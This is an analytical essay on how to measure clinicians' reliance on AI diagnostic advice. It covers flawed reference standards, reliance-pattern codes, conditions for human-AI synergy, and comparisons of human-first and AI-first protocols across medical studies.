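The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the standard. An AI trained on labels from the same raters breaks this assumption because it can learn their mistakes.

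If 100 of 1,000 scans have the wrong label, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time will match 810 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones, for a score of 82%. Suppose an AI also matches 810 of the correct labels, but has learned the raters' habits and repeats their mistake on 60 of the mislabelled scans. It will score 87%, higher than the radiologist, even though its true accuracy is 85% and the radiologist's is 90%.

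The same errors also distort measures of how much radiologists rely on the AI. On most of those 60 scans, the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong, but the test scores them the other way round. A radiologist who sticks to the right diagnosis will appear to be under-relying on the AI, and one who accepts the AI's answer will appear to have corrected a mistake. If the hospital later trains the AI on those final decisions, the mistake will be even harder to find.

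The obvious remedy is to test against something better than the training labels, such as surgery or a panel of different experts. A different panel may not be enough, though, because people can share mistakes across hospitals and with machines. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed 270 skin images to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. All of the study's AI models had contradicted the label on 190 of the images and matched it on the other 80. The dermatologists' majority diagnoses agreed with the labels with a kappa of 0.61 on the 80 images and 0.08 on the 190.

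One explanation is that the 190 images were hard. Another is that many were mislabeled, since a label is more likely to be wrong when every model predicts something else. But the dermatologists agreed less with one another on these images, which wouldn't happen if they could all see the right answer. Poor image quality can explain only some of the difficulty, because the dermatologists had trouble with blurred or low-quality pictures in just 18 of the 270 cases.

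Comparing an AI with an average of experts can also make the AI look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored the same material. The average correlation between two experts was only 0.158, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, while an AI judge's correlation with the experts' average was 0.715. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of 16 people is much steadier than any one of them. If the experts were all about equally reliable, each would have a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still below the AI's 0.715 but closer to it.

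*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a fairer design called leave-one-out. It takes 318 cases that three dermatologists had each reviewed, removes one dermatologist from the panel, and compares that dermatologist's performance with the AI's. The public data had merged the three sets of diagnoses into one list, so the researchers had to work out who had written what from the order of the confidence ratings. Anyone building a standard can spare others this trouble by recording which rater gave each label.

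### Majority, adjudicator or outcome

A majority vote is easy to take and removes many individual mistakes. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. But on a hard type of case that each reader gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when the readers are right more often than wrong, and it doesn't correct a prejudice that most of them share.

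Another option is to bring in a senior expert when the first readers disagree, or to have the readers talk it over. Using a senior expert gives more weight to skill, which seems to matter. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites a finding that differences in skill can explain 44% of the variation in diagnostic decisions about pneumonia. Discussion can bring out a detail that somebody missed. However, Elangovan and colleagues point out that a different adjudicator might have chosen a different answer, so they would count the adjudicator's label as one more opinion.

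Judging a decision by its outcome avoids relying on opinion. The Swedish screening trial, for example, counted the cancers that appeared after screening had found none. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since a doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of recovery isn't wrong just because the patient recovers. The decision also often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank that rejects a loan applicant can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

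*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines data on 2,676 patients at one American medical centre whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,650 died after life support was withdrawn, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered had it continued. Developers of an AI meant to advise on such patients must still decide what to train it on.

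The researchers built ten models that differed in how they handled the unknown outcomes. In one, they left those patients out. In another, they assumed that every withdrawal had been correct. In several, they used estimates from an international panel of 38 experts, for example by taking the average of three opinions or only the most hopeful one. Each choice is defensible but rests on an assumption that is false or that nobody can check.

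Among patients with known outcomes, all ten models had between a 92% and 93% chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't. But their predictions for the other patients differed widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing treatment. The model built on the assumption that past withdrawals were correct put 52% of these other patients at or below that threshold, while the model built on the most hopeful opinions put 0.6% there. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less and another gave more than 10%.

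Part of the spread comes from a further choice, to convert each expert's rating to the top of its range. "Small chance", meaning 5% to 10%, became 10%, which made the expert-based models' predictions more optimistic. But this rather supports the researchers' point. A hospital that tested any one of these models in the usual way would get a reassuring score and no sign that an equally good model would have given some patients the opposite advice.

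Schoeffer and colleagues suggest scoring models on the cases where the correct answer is known and reporting how much the models disagree on the rest. They also suggest having the AI predict something checkable, such as how experts judged similar patients. They leave open what it would mean to rely on an AI appropriately when nobody can know whether its advice was right.

One proposal is to judge the reasoning instead of the answer. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, treat over-reliance as a failure to consider how common positive cases are to begin with. Suppose 5% of cases are positive, and an AI flags 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A flagged case has only about a 32% chance of being positive. Someone who treats the flag as 90% certain has relied on it too much, whether or not the case is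 positive. This method works for individual cases that nobody can verify, but it needs the 90% and 10% rates, which normally come from testing the AI against a reference standard.

### Keeping the spread of opinions

All these methods produce one label per case. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza and colleagues argue that this often throws away useful information. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases, so the full set of majority labels matched no single radiologist's answers.

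Cabitza and colleagues propose an alternative called *perspectivism*. The weak version collects many opinions, perhaps through discussion, but may still reduce them to one label. The strong version keeps all the opinions when training and testing the AI. If 60% of raters find a comment offensive, the data keeps that figure, and an AI trained on it can warn a moderator that people are divided. Cabitza and colleagues think this more cautious advice might also reduce automation bias, but they offer no experiment to show it.

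One objection is that a spread of labels can't decide a case. The moderator has to remove the comment or leave it up, and "60% offensive" doesn't determine which. Preserving both sides also seems odd when radiologists disagree about whether a ligament is torn, because some of them are mistaken.

A decision needs a rule as well as a description of how raters split. A forum for children might remove anything that 20% of raters find offensive, while a forum for political debate might require 70%. Both can use the same labels, and either can change its threshold without relabelling everything. A majority label fixes the threshold at 50%, usually without anyone asking whether that suits the job. When scoring decisions, a tester can mark them right or wrong where raters overwhelmingly agree and treat the rest as disputed.

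This answers the objection better for offensive comments than for ligaments. Disagreement among radiologists is a useful sign of doubt, but it doesn't make both answers right. Cabitza and colleagues accept that separating legitimate differences from error is an unsolved problem, and that perspectivism costs more and makes an AI harder to validate.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that when experts are evenly split, even a measure that compares an AI with the whole spread of opinions may fail to tell an expert from someone guessing. Small panels also give a poor estimate of that spread. If three raters out of five call a comment offensive, the share of all such raters who would agree could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions, which is feasible for forum comments but expensive for knee scans. A cheaper compromise is to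 start with three raters and add more only when they disagree, but this misses cases where all three make the same mistake.

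## Recording who was right and measuring reliance

Once there is a reference standard, a tester can mark the initial judgment, the advice and the final decision in each case as 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The three digits, in that order, form a code for the case. If a radiologist correctly sees a torn ligament but switches to the AI's "normal", the code is 100.

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza and colleagues call the eight possible codes *reliance patterns*. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the seven clinical datasets analysed in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026). One dataset is the human-first half of the 2023 knee study. In the other, endoscopists judged growths in the bowel from video clips.

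| Code | What happened | Name used by Cabitza's group | Knee MRI | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, person stays wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, person changes to the right answer | beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person keeps a wrong judgment against right advice | detrimental self-reliance | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person drops a wrong judgment for right advice | beneficial over-reliance | 46 | 827 |
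| 100 | Person gives up a right judgment for wrong advice | detrimental over-reliance | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person keeps a right judgment against wrong advice | beneficial self-reliance | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, person changes to a wrong answer | detrimental under-reliance | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, person stays right | beneficial reliance | 947 | 6,464 |

The names are easy to misread because over-reliance here covers any switch to the AI's answer. Even 011, where the advice corrects the person's mistake, is called "beneficial over-reliance". The harmful cases are 100 for over-reliance and 010 for under-reliance. The code 000 is less clear. The person was wrong before seeing the advice, so the AI didn't cause the error, but the person may have missed a chance to catch it.

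An older way of scoring ignores the initial judgment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the naming schemes. The older one counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, so it puts 000 and 100 in the same category. In the knee study, that would make 103 cases of over-reliance, although the radiologist gave up a right judgment in only 21 of them.

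Both ways of scoring are still common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older scheme, ten used one that compares the initial judgment with the final decision, and two used the scheme of Cabitza's group. Papers may differ in which codes they count as "over-reliance", so it helps to check this before comparing their rates.

### Two rates to report together

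The most informative cases are those where the person and the AI start out disagreeing and one of them is right. They give two rates:

right judgments kept against wrong advice = 101 / (101 + 100)

right advice adopted over wrong judgments = 011 / (011 + 010)

In the knee study, the radiologists kept 202 of 223 right judgments (91%) but adopted right advice in only 46 of 284 cases (16%).

These rates go by several names. Schemmer and colleagues, whose formulas Casolin and colleagues reproduce, call them *relative self-reliance* (RSR) and *relative AI reliance* (RAIR). *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* calls them "relative beneficial distrust" (RBD) and "relative beneficial over-trust" (RBOT). The preprint's text equates Schemmer's terms with different abbreviations, but Schemmer's formulas match those for RBD and RBOT.

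The two rates should be read together. Someone who never changes their mind scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always follows the AI scores the reverse. If people switch at random, the two rates add up to about 100%, so a higher total suggests that they have some sense of who is right.

The radiologists' total was 107%. They switched to right advice 16% of the time and to wrong advice 9% of the time, so they seldom switched and were only slightly better than chance at choosing when. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right judgments and switched to right advice 77% of the time, for a total of 141%. They switched to wrong advice far more often than the radiologists did, but they were also much better at telling right advice from wrong.

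In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead. Their measure of automation bias is the odds that a case is a 100 divided by the odds that it is a 101, with both odds calculated over all cases in the dataset. A matching ratio compares 010 with 011. In Casolin and colleagues' summary of the results from four medical studies, wrong advice had a more harmful influence when it came with an explanation. The evidence on whether explanations helped people accept right advice was mixed.

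An automation-bias ratio above 1 means that people gave up right judgments more often than they kept them. That threshold is very lenient. The endoscopists gave up over a third of their right judgments when the advice was wrong, yet their ratio of about 0.54 looks reassuring. The plain rate at which people give up right judgments is easier to understand and harder to misuse.

### Why a pair beats the AI or falls behind it

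The codes also explain exactly where the pair gains or loses accuracy. The final decision is right when a code ends in 1, and the AI is right when the middle digit is 1. Letting each code stand for its share of all cases:

pair − AI = (001 + 011 + 101 + 111) − (010 + 011 + 110 + 111)

The patterns 011 and 111 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves:

pair − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The first bracket is the good overrides minus the bad ones. The second covers the odd cases where the person and the AI agreed and the person changed the answer anyway. The same subtraction for the person, who starts out right when the first digit is 1, gives:

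pair − person = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

In the knee study, the radiologists made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones, a net loss of 36 cases. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. The pair therefore got 46 fewer of the 1,548 cases right than the AI alone, scoring 77% to the AI's 80%. Compared with the radiologists alone, the pair gained 25 cases from switches to the AI's answer and lost the same 10. This put it one percentage point above the radiologists but still below the AI, a result called augmentation without synergy.

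The endoscopists made 954 good overrides and 251 bad ones. They also gained 287 cases by switching to the AI's answer. The endoscopists and the AI together scored 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

The table also gives an upper limit on accuracy. Someone who always picked whichever of the two was right would have been wrong only when both started out wrong. Their accuracy would have been about 95% for the knees and 87% for the bowel growths. Nobody could reach those figures in practice, because that would require already knowing the answer.

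Campagner and colleagues prove four theorems about when synergy occurs. If people never change an answer that they and the AI agree on, there is synergy exactly when 101 exceeds 010 and 011 exceeds 100. They call these two conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. In a second theorem, people may change agreed answers. If the changed answers are right at least as often as they are wrong, the two conditions are still enough for synergy but no longer necessary.

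A third concerns what they call appropriate reliance, meaning that people adopt right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they adopt it. This guarantees synergy only under further conditions. Suppose that in 100 cases only the AI is right, and in 20 only the person is. The person adopts the AI's advice in 70 of the 100 and keeps their own judgment in 18 of the 20. This meets both parts of the definition, but the pair gets 18 cases right that the AI alone would get wrong, and gets 30 wrong that the AI alone would get right. When the AI is much stronger than the person, the person has to accept right advice nearly all the time just to match the AI's accuracy.

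The most general theorem has no such assumptions. It states that there is synergy if and only if both of these hold:

101 − 010 > 110 − 001

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

Moving the right-hand terms to the left gives the two accounting formulas above, each required to be greater than zero. So the theorem holds for any table of counts, whatever the people and the AI were like. It helps locate a failure by showing which bracket lowered the pair's performance, but it can't explain why radiologists kept 238 wrong judgments or what would have changed their minds.

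### How solid is the endoscopists' success?

The bowel data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 21 endoscopists in five countries watched 504 clips from real colonoscopies and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a kind that can become cancerous. Laboratory examination of the tissue served as the reference standard. In the first session, the software only drew a box around the growth. In the second, it also displayed a diagnosis.

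The AI's advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. The endoscopists seem to have benefited more from right advice than they were harmed by wrong advice because they judged how sure the AI was. Its diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, and they took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% if it seemed very unsure. The AI was in fact right more often when it seemed very confident (91%) than when it seemed very unsure (67%).

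Experts gained less than novices and were more easily led into errors. Reverberi and colleagues point out that experts were especially willing to accept an incorrect AI diagnosis of adenoma, which may be prudent, since missing an adenoma is usually worse than a false alarm. Reliance patterns give both mistakes equal weight, so a sensible precaution can look like over-reliance.

Some of the switches in these counts would have happened without any advice, because at least two weeks separated an endoscopist's two viewings of a clip, which leaves room for the occasion noise described in the previous section. When the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, the endoscopist's second answer was still right 18% of the time. In the knee study, where radiologists revised their answers on the spot, this happened in one case out of 83.

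The other concerns the AI's score of 73%, which counts an output as wrong whenever the endoscopist found it unclear or didn't notice it. When the researchers used an algorithm to read the output instead, still counting unclear outputs as errors, the AI scored 79.3%. About 6% of outputs were unclear by that reading. Tossing a coin for those would raise the AI's score to roughly 82%, and doing the same for the few clips on which the endoscopists were uncertain would raise the pair's score to about 81%. The advice clearly helped the endoscopists, but whether they also beat the AI depends on how one scores its unclear outputs.

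### Is there a "dominance trap"?

Four of the seven datasets showed no synergy. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. If they are right, people in those four datasets should often have abandoned correct judgments to follow wrong advice, which can be checked against the published counts.

| Dataset | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Right judgments kept | Right advice adopted |
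|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

In the four failures (the first four rows), people gave up right judgments 9% to 15% of the time and kept wrong judgments against right advice 59% to 84% of the time. They seem to have overruled the AI too often. The endoscopists judging bowel growths gave up right judgments most often, 36% of the time, and their pairing with the AI had the second-best result relative to the AI alone, after the spinal X-rays.

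Without over-reliance, the radiologists would never have given up a correct judgment and would have got 21 more knees right. Their total of 1,217 would still have been below the AI's 1,242, but they could have overtaken it by accepting correct advice in 47 of the 238 cases where they rejected it, about one in five. Eliminating over-reliance would also have left the pair behind the AI in the ECG and bleeding studies. It would have been enough to close the gap only in the inflammation study, where the pair was 21 decisions behind out of 4,480.

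A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the AI was more accurate than the people in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases where only the person is right, so there are fewer good overrides to offset the bad ones. In the bleeding study, only the person was right in 485 cases, and only the AI was right in 1,025. The name "Human Correction" makes it easy to miss that it fails in these datasets mainly because people made so many bad overrides.

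A dominance trap could still exist in a form the codes don't capture. People may put less effort into their initial judgments when they expect good advice, and none of the seven datasets tests this. Most of the datasets also used a simulated AI that was hardly dominant, since it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

An earlier paper by much of the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion from overlapping data. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found that clinicians in the knee, ECG and endoscopy studies stuck to their own wrong judgments, a pattern they call *self-anchoring bias*. On the knee scans, self-anchoring scored 6.94 and automation bias 0.02, where 1 is the dividing line for both. The paper suggested making radiologists more aware of how the AI could help them.

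The counts need some caution. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans should produce 1,440 cases, but the counts add up to 1,548. Seven orthopaedic surgeons reading 12 spinal X-rays should produce 84, but the total is 288. The ECG total is exactly double the expected number, perhaps because those readers could revise their answers twice. The knee counts also give 5.9 and 0.09 for the two biases instead of 6.94 and 0.02. These discrepancies don't reverse the direction of the knee result, but the spinal X-ray results are weak evidence until someone explains the extra cases.

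### Following too seldom, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this sort of contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person would apparently have done better to follow the AI more. Yet researchers often report that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each choice by whether the advice turned out to be right, something the person couldn't know at the time.

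One way to measure reliance is to count how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The person is then compared with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and knows how often each party is right on similar cases. The comparison distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from losses caused by following it on the wrong cases.

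Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. On the 60 sharp scans the AI is right 48 times, and on the 40 blurred ones it is right 10 times. Always following the AI gets 58 right, and always following the radiologist gets 42. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, and gets 48 + 30 = 78 right.

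Suppose the actual radiologist follows the AI on 40 of the 100 scans and gets 55 right. Someone who follows it exactly 40 times can get at most 66 right, by following it only on sharp scans. So the radiologist loses 12 correct decisions by following the AI too seldom (78 − 66) and 11 by following it on the wrong scans (66 − 55). Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide each by 20, the most that combining the radiologist and the AI could add to the AI's 58, to get 0.6 and 0.55.

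Telling the radiologist how accurate the AI is might reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, the radiologist has to learn that the AI makes its mistakes on blurred scans.

The benchmark is also more realistic than the ceiling calculated from the codes. With hindsight, someone could get all 100 of these scans right, but a perfectly rational radiologist would get only 78. The benchmark is hard to estimate because a tester has to decide which features of a case matter and needs enough cases of each type. If every scan is treated as its own type, the benchmark equals the hindsight ceiling and is no longer useful.

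*Under what influence* objects that this way of measuring reliance leaves out whether people reject wrong advice. The criticism is fair for the reliance level by itself, but following wrong advice on a blurred scan counts as discrimination loss.

### Measuring influence

*Under what influence* proposes its own set of measures, because agreement with an AI is weak evidence that the AI influenced the decision. Radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's answer on 71% of the knee cases, but their initial decisions, made before they saw that answer, already matched on 67%. The *influence index* subtracts the initial agreement from the final agreement, after correcting both for chance much as kappa does. It was 0.27 for the spinal X-rays, 0.18 for the ECGs and zero for the knee scans. The knee figure should probably be a little above zero, because the index was positive in every subgroup of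 radiologists.

This index shows whether people moved towards the AI, but not whether they should have. To measure that, the researchers use *appropriate influence*. They count the cases in which a person adopted right advice or avoided a wrong answer despite wrong advice. They also count cases where both parties were right and the person became more confident, or both were wrong and the person became less confident. They compare the total with what chance would produce. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The knee study scored −0.59, which is worse than chance.

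Using confidence is a good idea in principle, because advice can affect people without changing their answer. But a radiologist who is already certain and right can't become more confident when the AI agrees, and the measure counts that as a failure. Much of the poor knee score may come from the 947 cases in which everyone was right from the start.

The researchers also prefer odds ratios to the two simple rates because the ratios use every case in the dataset, which they expect to make the estimates more precise. It's hard to see how it would, since only 223 knee cases show what radiologists do when they are right and the AI is wrong, and the other 1,325 add no information about that.

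Their "number needed of decisions" is more likely to mislead a hospital. It is meant to be the number of decisions with AI support needed to avoid one error, and they put it at 19 for the knee study. But radiologists with AI support got only 15 more of the 1,548 cases right than radiologists alone, or one error avoided in about 103 decisions. The published figure comes from a conversion formula that starts with how much radiologists differ from one another. Dividing the number of cases by the net gain in correct answers is simpler and needs no assumptions.

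### What the codes can't show

The codes are of little use for measuring reliance when a person and an AI agree from the start, as they did on two-thirds of the knee cases. If both miss a tear, the AI's advice may have reassured a radiologist who would otherwise have taken a second look and found it. The case is coded 000 whether that happened or the radiologist ignored the AI.

Marking answers only as right or wrong also hides some switches. With a longer list of diagnoses, a doctor might drop one wrong answer for a different wrong answer from the AI. This is also recorded as 000, although the doctor clearly relied on the advice. Testers should record the answers themselves as well as whether they were right.

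A test may also contain too few cases that are useful for measuring over-reliance. If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the person is right and the advice wrong in only about 4% of cases. A test of 1,000 cases would contain about 40 of these. If the person keeps their right judgment in 30 of those 40, the true rate could be roughly 60% to 86%. The better the AI, the larger the test has to be to measure over-reliance. The uncertainty is greater if the same few people judge the same few cases, because their answers aren't independent.

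A tester can get more cases where the AI is wrong by planting wrong advice, but this makes the AI less accurate than the one people will use, and participants may notice and trust it less. Changing the AI also changes which cases are used to calculate the reliance rates. A better model might err only on scans that radiologists also find hard. Radiologists would then give up a larger share of their right judgments when the model errs, even if they were no more deferential than before.

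Asking people how much they trust the AI avoids the need for large tests, but it doesn't measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis stress that trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what someone does in a particular case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people can rely on a system they don't trust, for example because they are short of time. A trust questionnaire may help explain a pattern of reliance, but it can't replace measuring that pattern.

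All of this depends on having an initial judgment, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workplaces never record one. When people see the advice from the start, there are only four outcomes: they follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice, or override wrong advice. These outcomes are enough to compare the pair with the AI, because the difference in their number of correct decisions equals correct overrides minus incorrect ones. In the knee study, it would be 203 − 249 = −46, as before.

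The comparison with the person alone is missing. Higher accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise without people getting any better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and people follow it on a random 70% of cases. They will be right 58% of the time. If a new interface gets them to follow it on a random 90%, they will be right 66% of the time.

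## Choosing who judges first

A *collaboration protocol* is a fixed set of rules for who judges when, who sees what and who decides. It determines whether anyone records an initial judgment. In a *human-first* protocol, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In an *AI-first* protocol, the person sees the advice from the start.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer protects their independent view and leaves a record that a tester can score. Showing the AI's answer first may help them see the case better, for example by drawing a tired radiologist's attention to a faint tear. The usual worry about showing it first is *anchoring*, a pull towards the first answer a person considers. People can also anchor on their own answers, as the knee radiologists seem to have done, so asking for an initial judgment may only replace one anchor with another.

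### Rams and hounds

Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, with one experiment on knee scans and another on ECGs. In the knee experiment, described at the start, 12 radiologists read half of their 240 scans human-first and half AI-first. In each order, half of the scans came with an explanation, a heat map of the regions most relevant to the AI's answer.

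In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these readers, 21 were randomly assigned to go human-first and 23 to go AI-first. After giving a diagnosis with the advice in view, they saw a written explanation and could revise their answer once more. The readers believed the explanations came from the AI, but a cardiologist had written them and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant.

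| Accuracy | Knee MRI, less expert | Knee MRI, more expert | ECG, novices | ECG, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 77% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Human-first, advice only | 84% | 85% | 63% | 68% |
| Human-first, advice and explanation | 73% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| AI-first, advice only | 81% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| AI-first, advice and explanation | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

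AI-first did better than human-first in both experiments, which surprised the researchers. The gap was very large on the ECGs, where AI-first readers scored 82% to 83% and human-first readers scored 63% to 69%. AI-first novices did as well as AI-first experts, and both groups did much better than the AI alone.

Explanations made little difference except in the human-first half of the knee study, where they lowered accuracy from 84% to 73% among the less expert radiologists and from 85% to 80% among the more expert ones. The heat maps made radiologists more willing to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over both orders, explanations had no statistically significant effect in either experiment. Cabitza's group calls this kind of useless or harmful effect the "white-box paradox", and a later section covers the other evidence on it.

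The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the advantage of AI-first. One is that people who have already chosen a diagnosis defend it when the AI disagrees and relax when it agrees. People who see the case and the AI's reading together might instead try to improve on that reading or make use of it.

The other reason is based on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On this account, human-first readers answer intuitively, and the AI's advice comes too late to make them think the case through. With AI-first, the AI's answer replaces the reader's intuitive one, and the reader goes straight to examining it.

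Neither experiment tested these ideas. The first idea fits the reliance counts, since human-first radiologists adopted correct advice in only 16% of the cases where they needed it. The second idea is less plausible for specialists who have just examined a knee in three planes.

### How much of the gap comes from the order

The knee result is weaker than it looks. When the 12 radiologists got advice alone, their accuracy was about 85% if they judged first and 84% if they saw the AI's advice first. When heat maps explained the advice, the figures were about 78% and 85%. So the whole advantage of AI-first came from the scans with heat maps, where radiologists did unusually badly when they judged first. No difference between knee protocols was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with so few people. Each radiologist also read different scans in the two orders, and one set may have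 been easier.

The ECG gap is too large to dismiss in this way, but a different group of readers worked in each order. We don't know how the AI-first readers would have done alone, because they never gave an unaided answer. Random assignment makes a big difference in skill between the groups unlikely, but with just over 20 people in each, a moderate one is still possible.

The order of the cases may also have helped. The researchers made sure that the AI's advice was right on the first five ECGs, to avoid putting readers off it early. The advice was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs overall, and so on only nine of the remaining 15. Readers in both groups had this start, but it may have mattered more for those who saw the advice before forming a view. If the AI had made an obvious mistake on the second case, it might not have done so well as a "ram".

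Nobody can measure over-reliance among the AI-first readers without their initial judgments, but their scores limit how often they could have followed the AI's wrong advice. Accepting every piece of right advice would have given them only 70%, so to reach 82% they must have been right on at least 40% of the ECGs where the AI was wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues still recommend human-first protocols at the start of a project and for short periods at regular intervals afterwards, because these protocols produce initial human judgments that can be checked. A hospital could work AI-first most of the time and use the human-first periods to check whether its doctors are losing skill or deferring too much to the AI.

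### Flags on dog X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders using a real AI. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven worked AI-first and eight worked human-first.

Accuracy was 91% when the AI judged first, 90% when the human judged first and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here because always answering "absent" would have scored 93%. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect a difference this small between the two orders.

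The researchers measured anchoring without initial judgments by using the software's red flag, which appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look about equally suspicious, so a jump in reporting rates there suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. For human-first radiologists, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%.

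The flags can't explain most of that 15-point jump, because human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. The findings above the line were probably also easier to see. The extra 13 points among AI-first radiologists are therefore a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flag first.

Anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. For findings with the most trustworthy reference standard, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first scored 96% when it was right, against 94% for those who judged first. When the advice was wrong, they scored 62%, against 66%. The effect almost disappeared for findings that would need urgent care, perhaps because radiologists looked more carefully at those regardless of the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues examined the role of urgency only after seeing the results, so this pattern needs confirming.

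The experiment also casts doubt on the common objection that human-first takes longer. Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both orders, although individuals varied so much that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. A more serious problem is that radiologists seldom used the AI's advice once they had answered, changing their minds on only 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed.

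### A randomised trial with a language model

The evidence so far comes from AIs that choose from a short list of answers or name a single diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order in which doctors and AI judge a case, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing who or what had written them.

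Of these doctors, 27 used the AI from the start. The other 43 answered first using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and could discuss the case with it.

The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage to a 2-point disadvantage for having the AI go first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it can't show that the two orders work equally well.

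The 75% benchmark comes from the initial answers of the doctors who went first, not from a separate group, so it isn't fully independent. Some of their improvement to 82% may have come from taking a second look at the case.

The AI alone did at least as well as either group of doctors, and neither group showed synergy. The AI's score is 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results section. The 90% is probably the median, rounded up from the 89.5% given in the discussion, and the 87% is probably the average. Both figures come from just 30 answers, five for each case.

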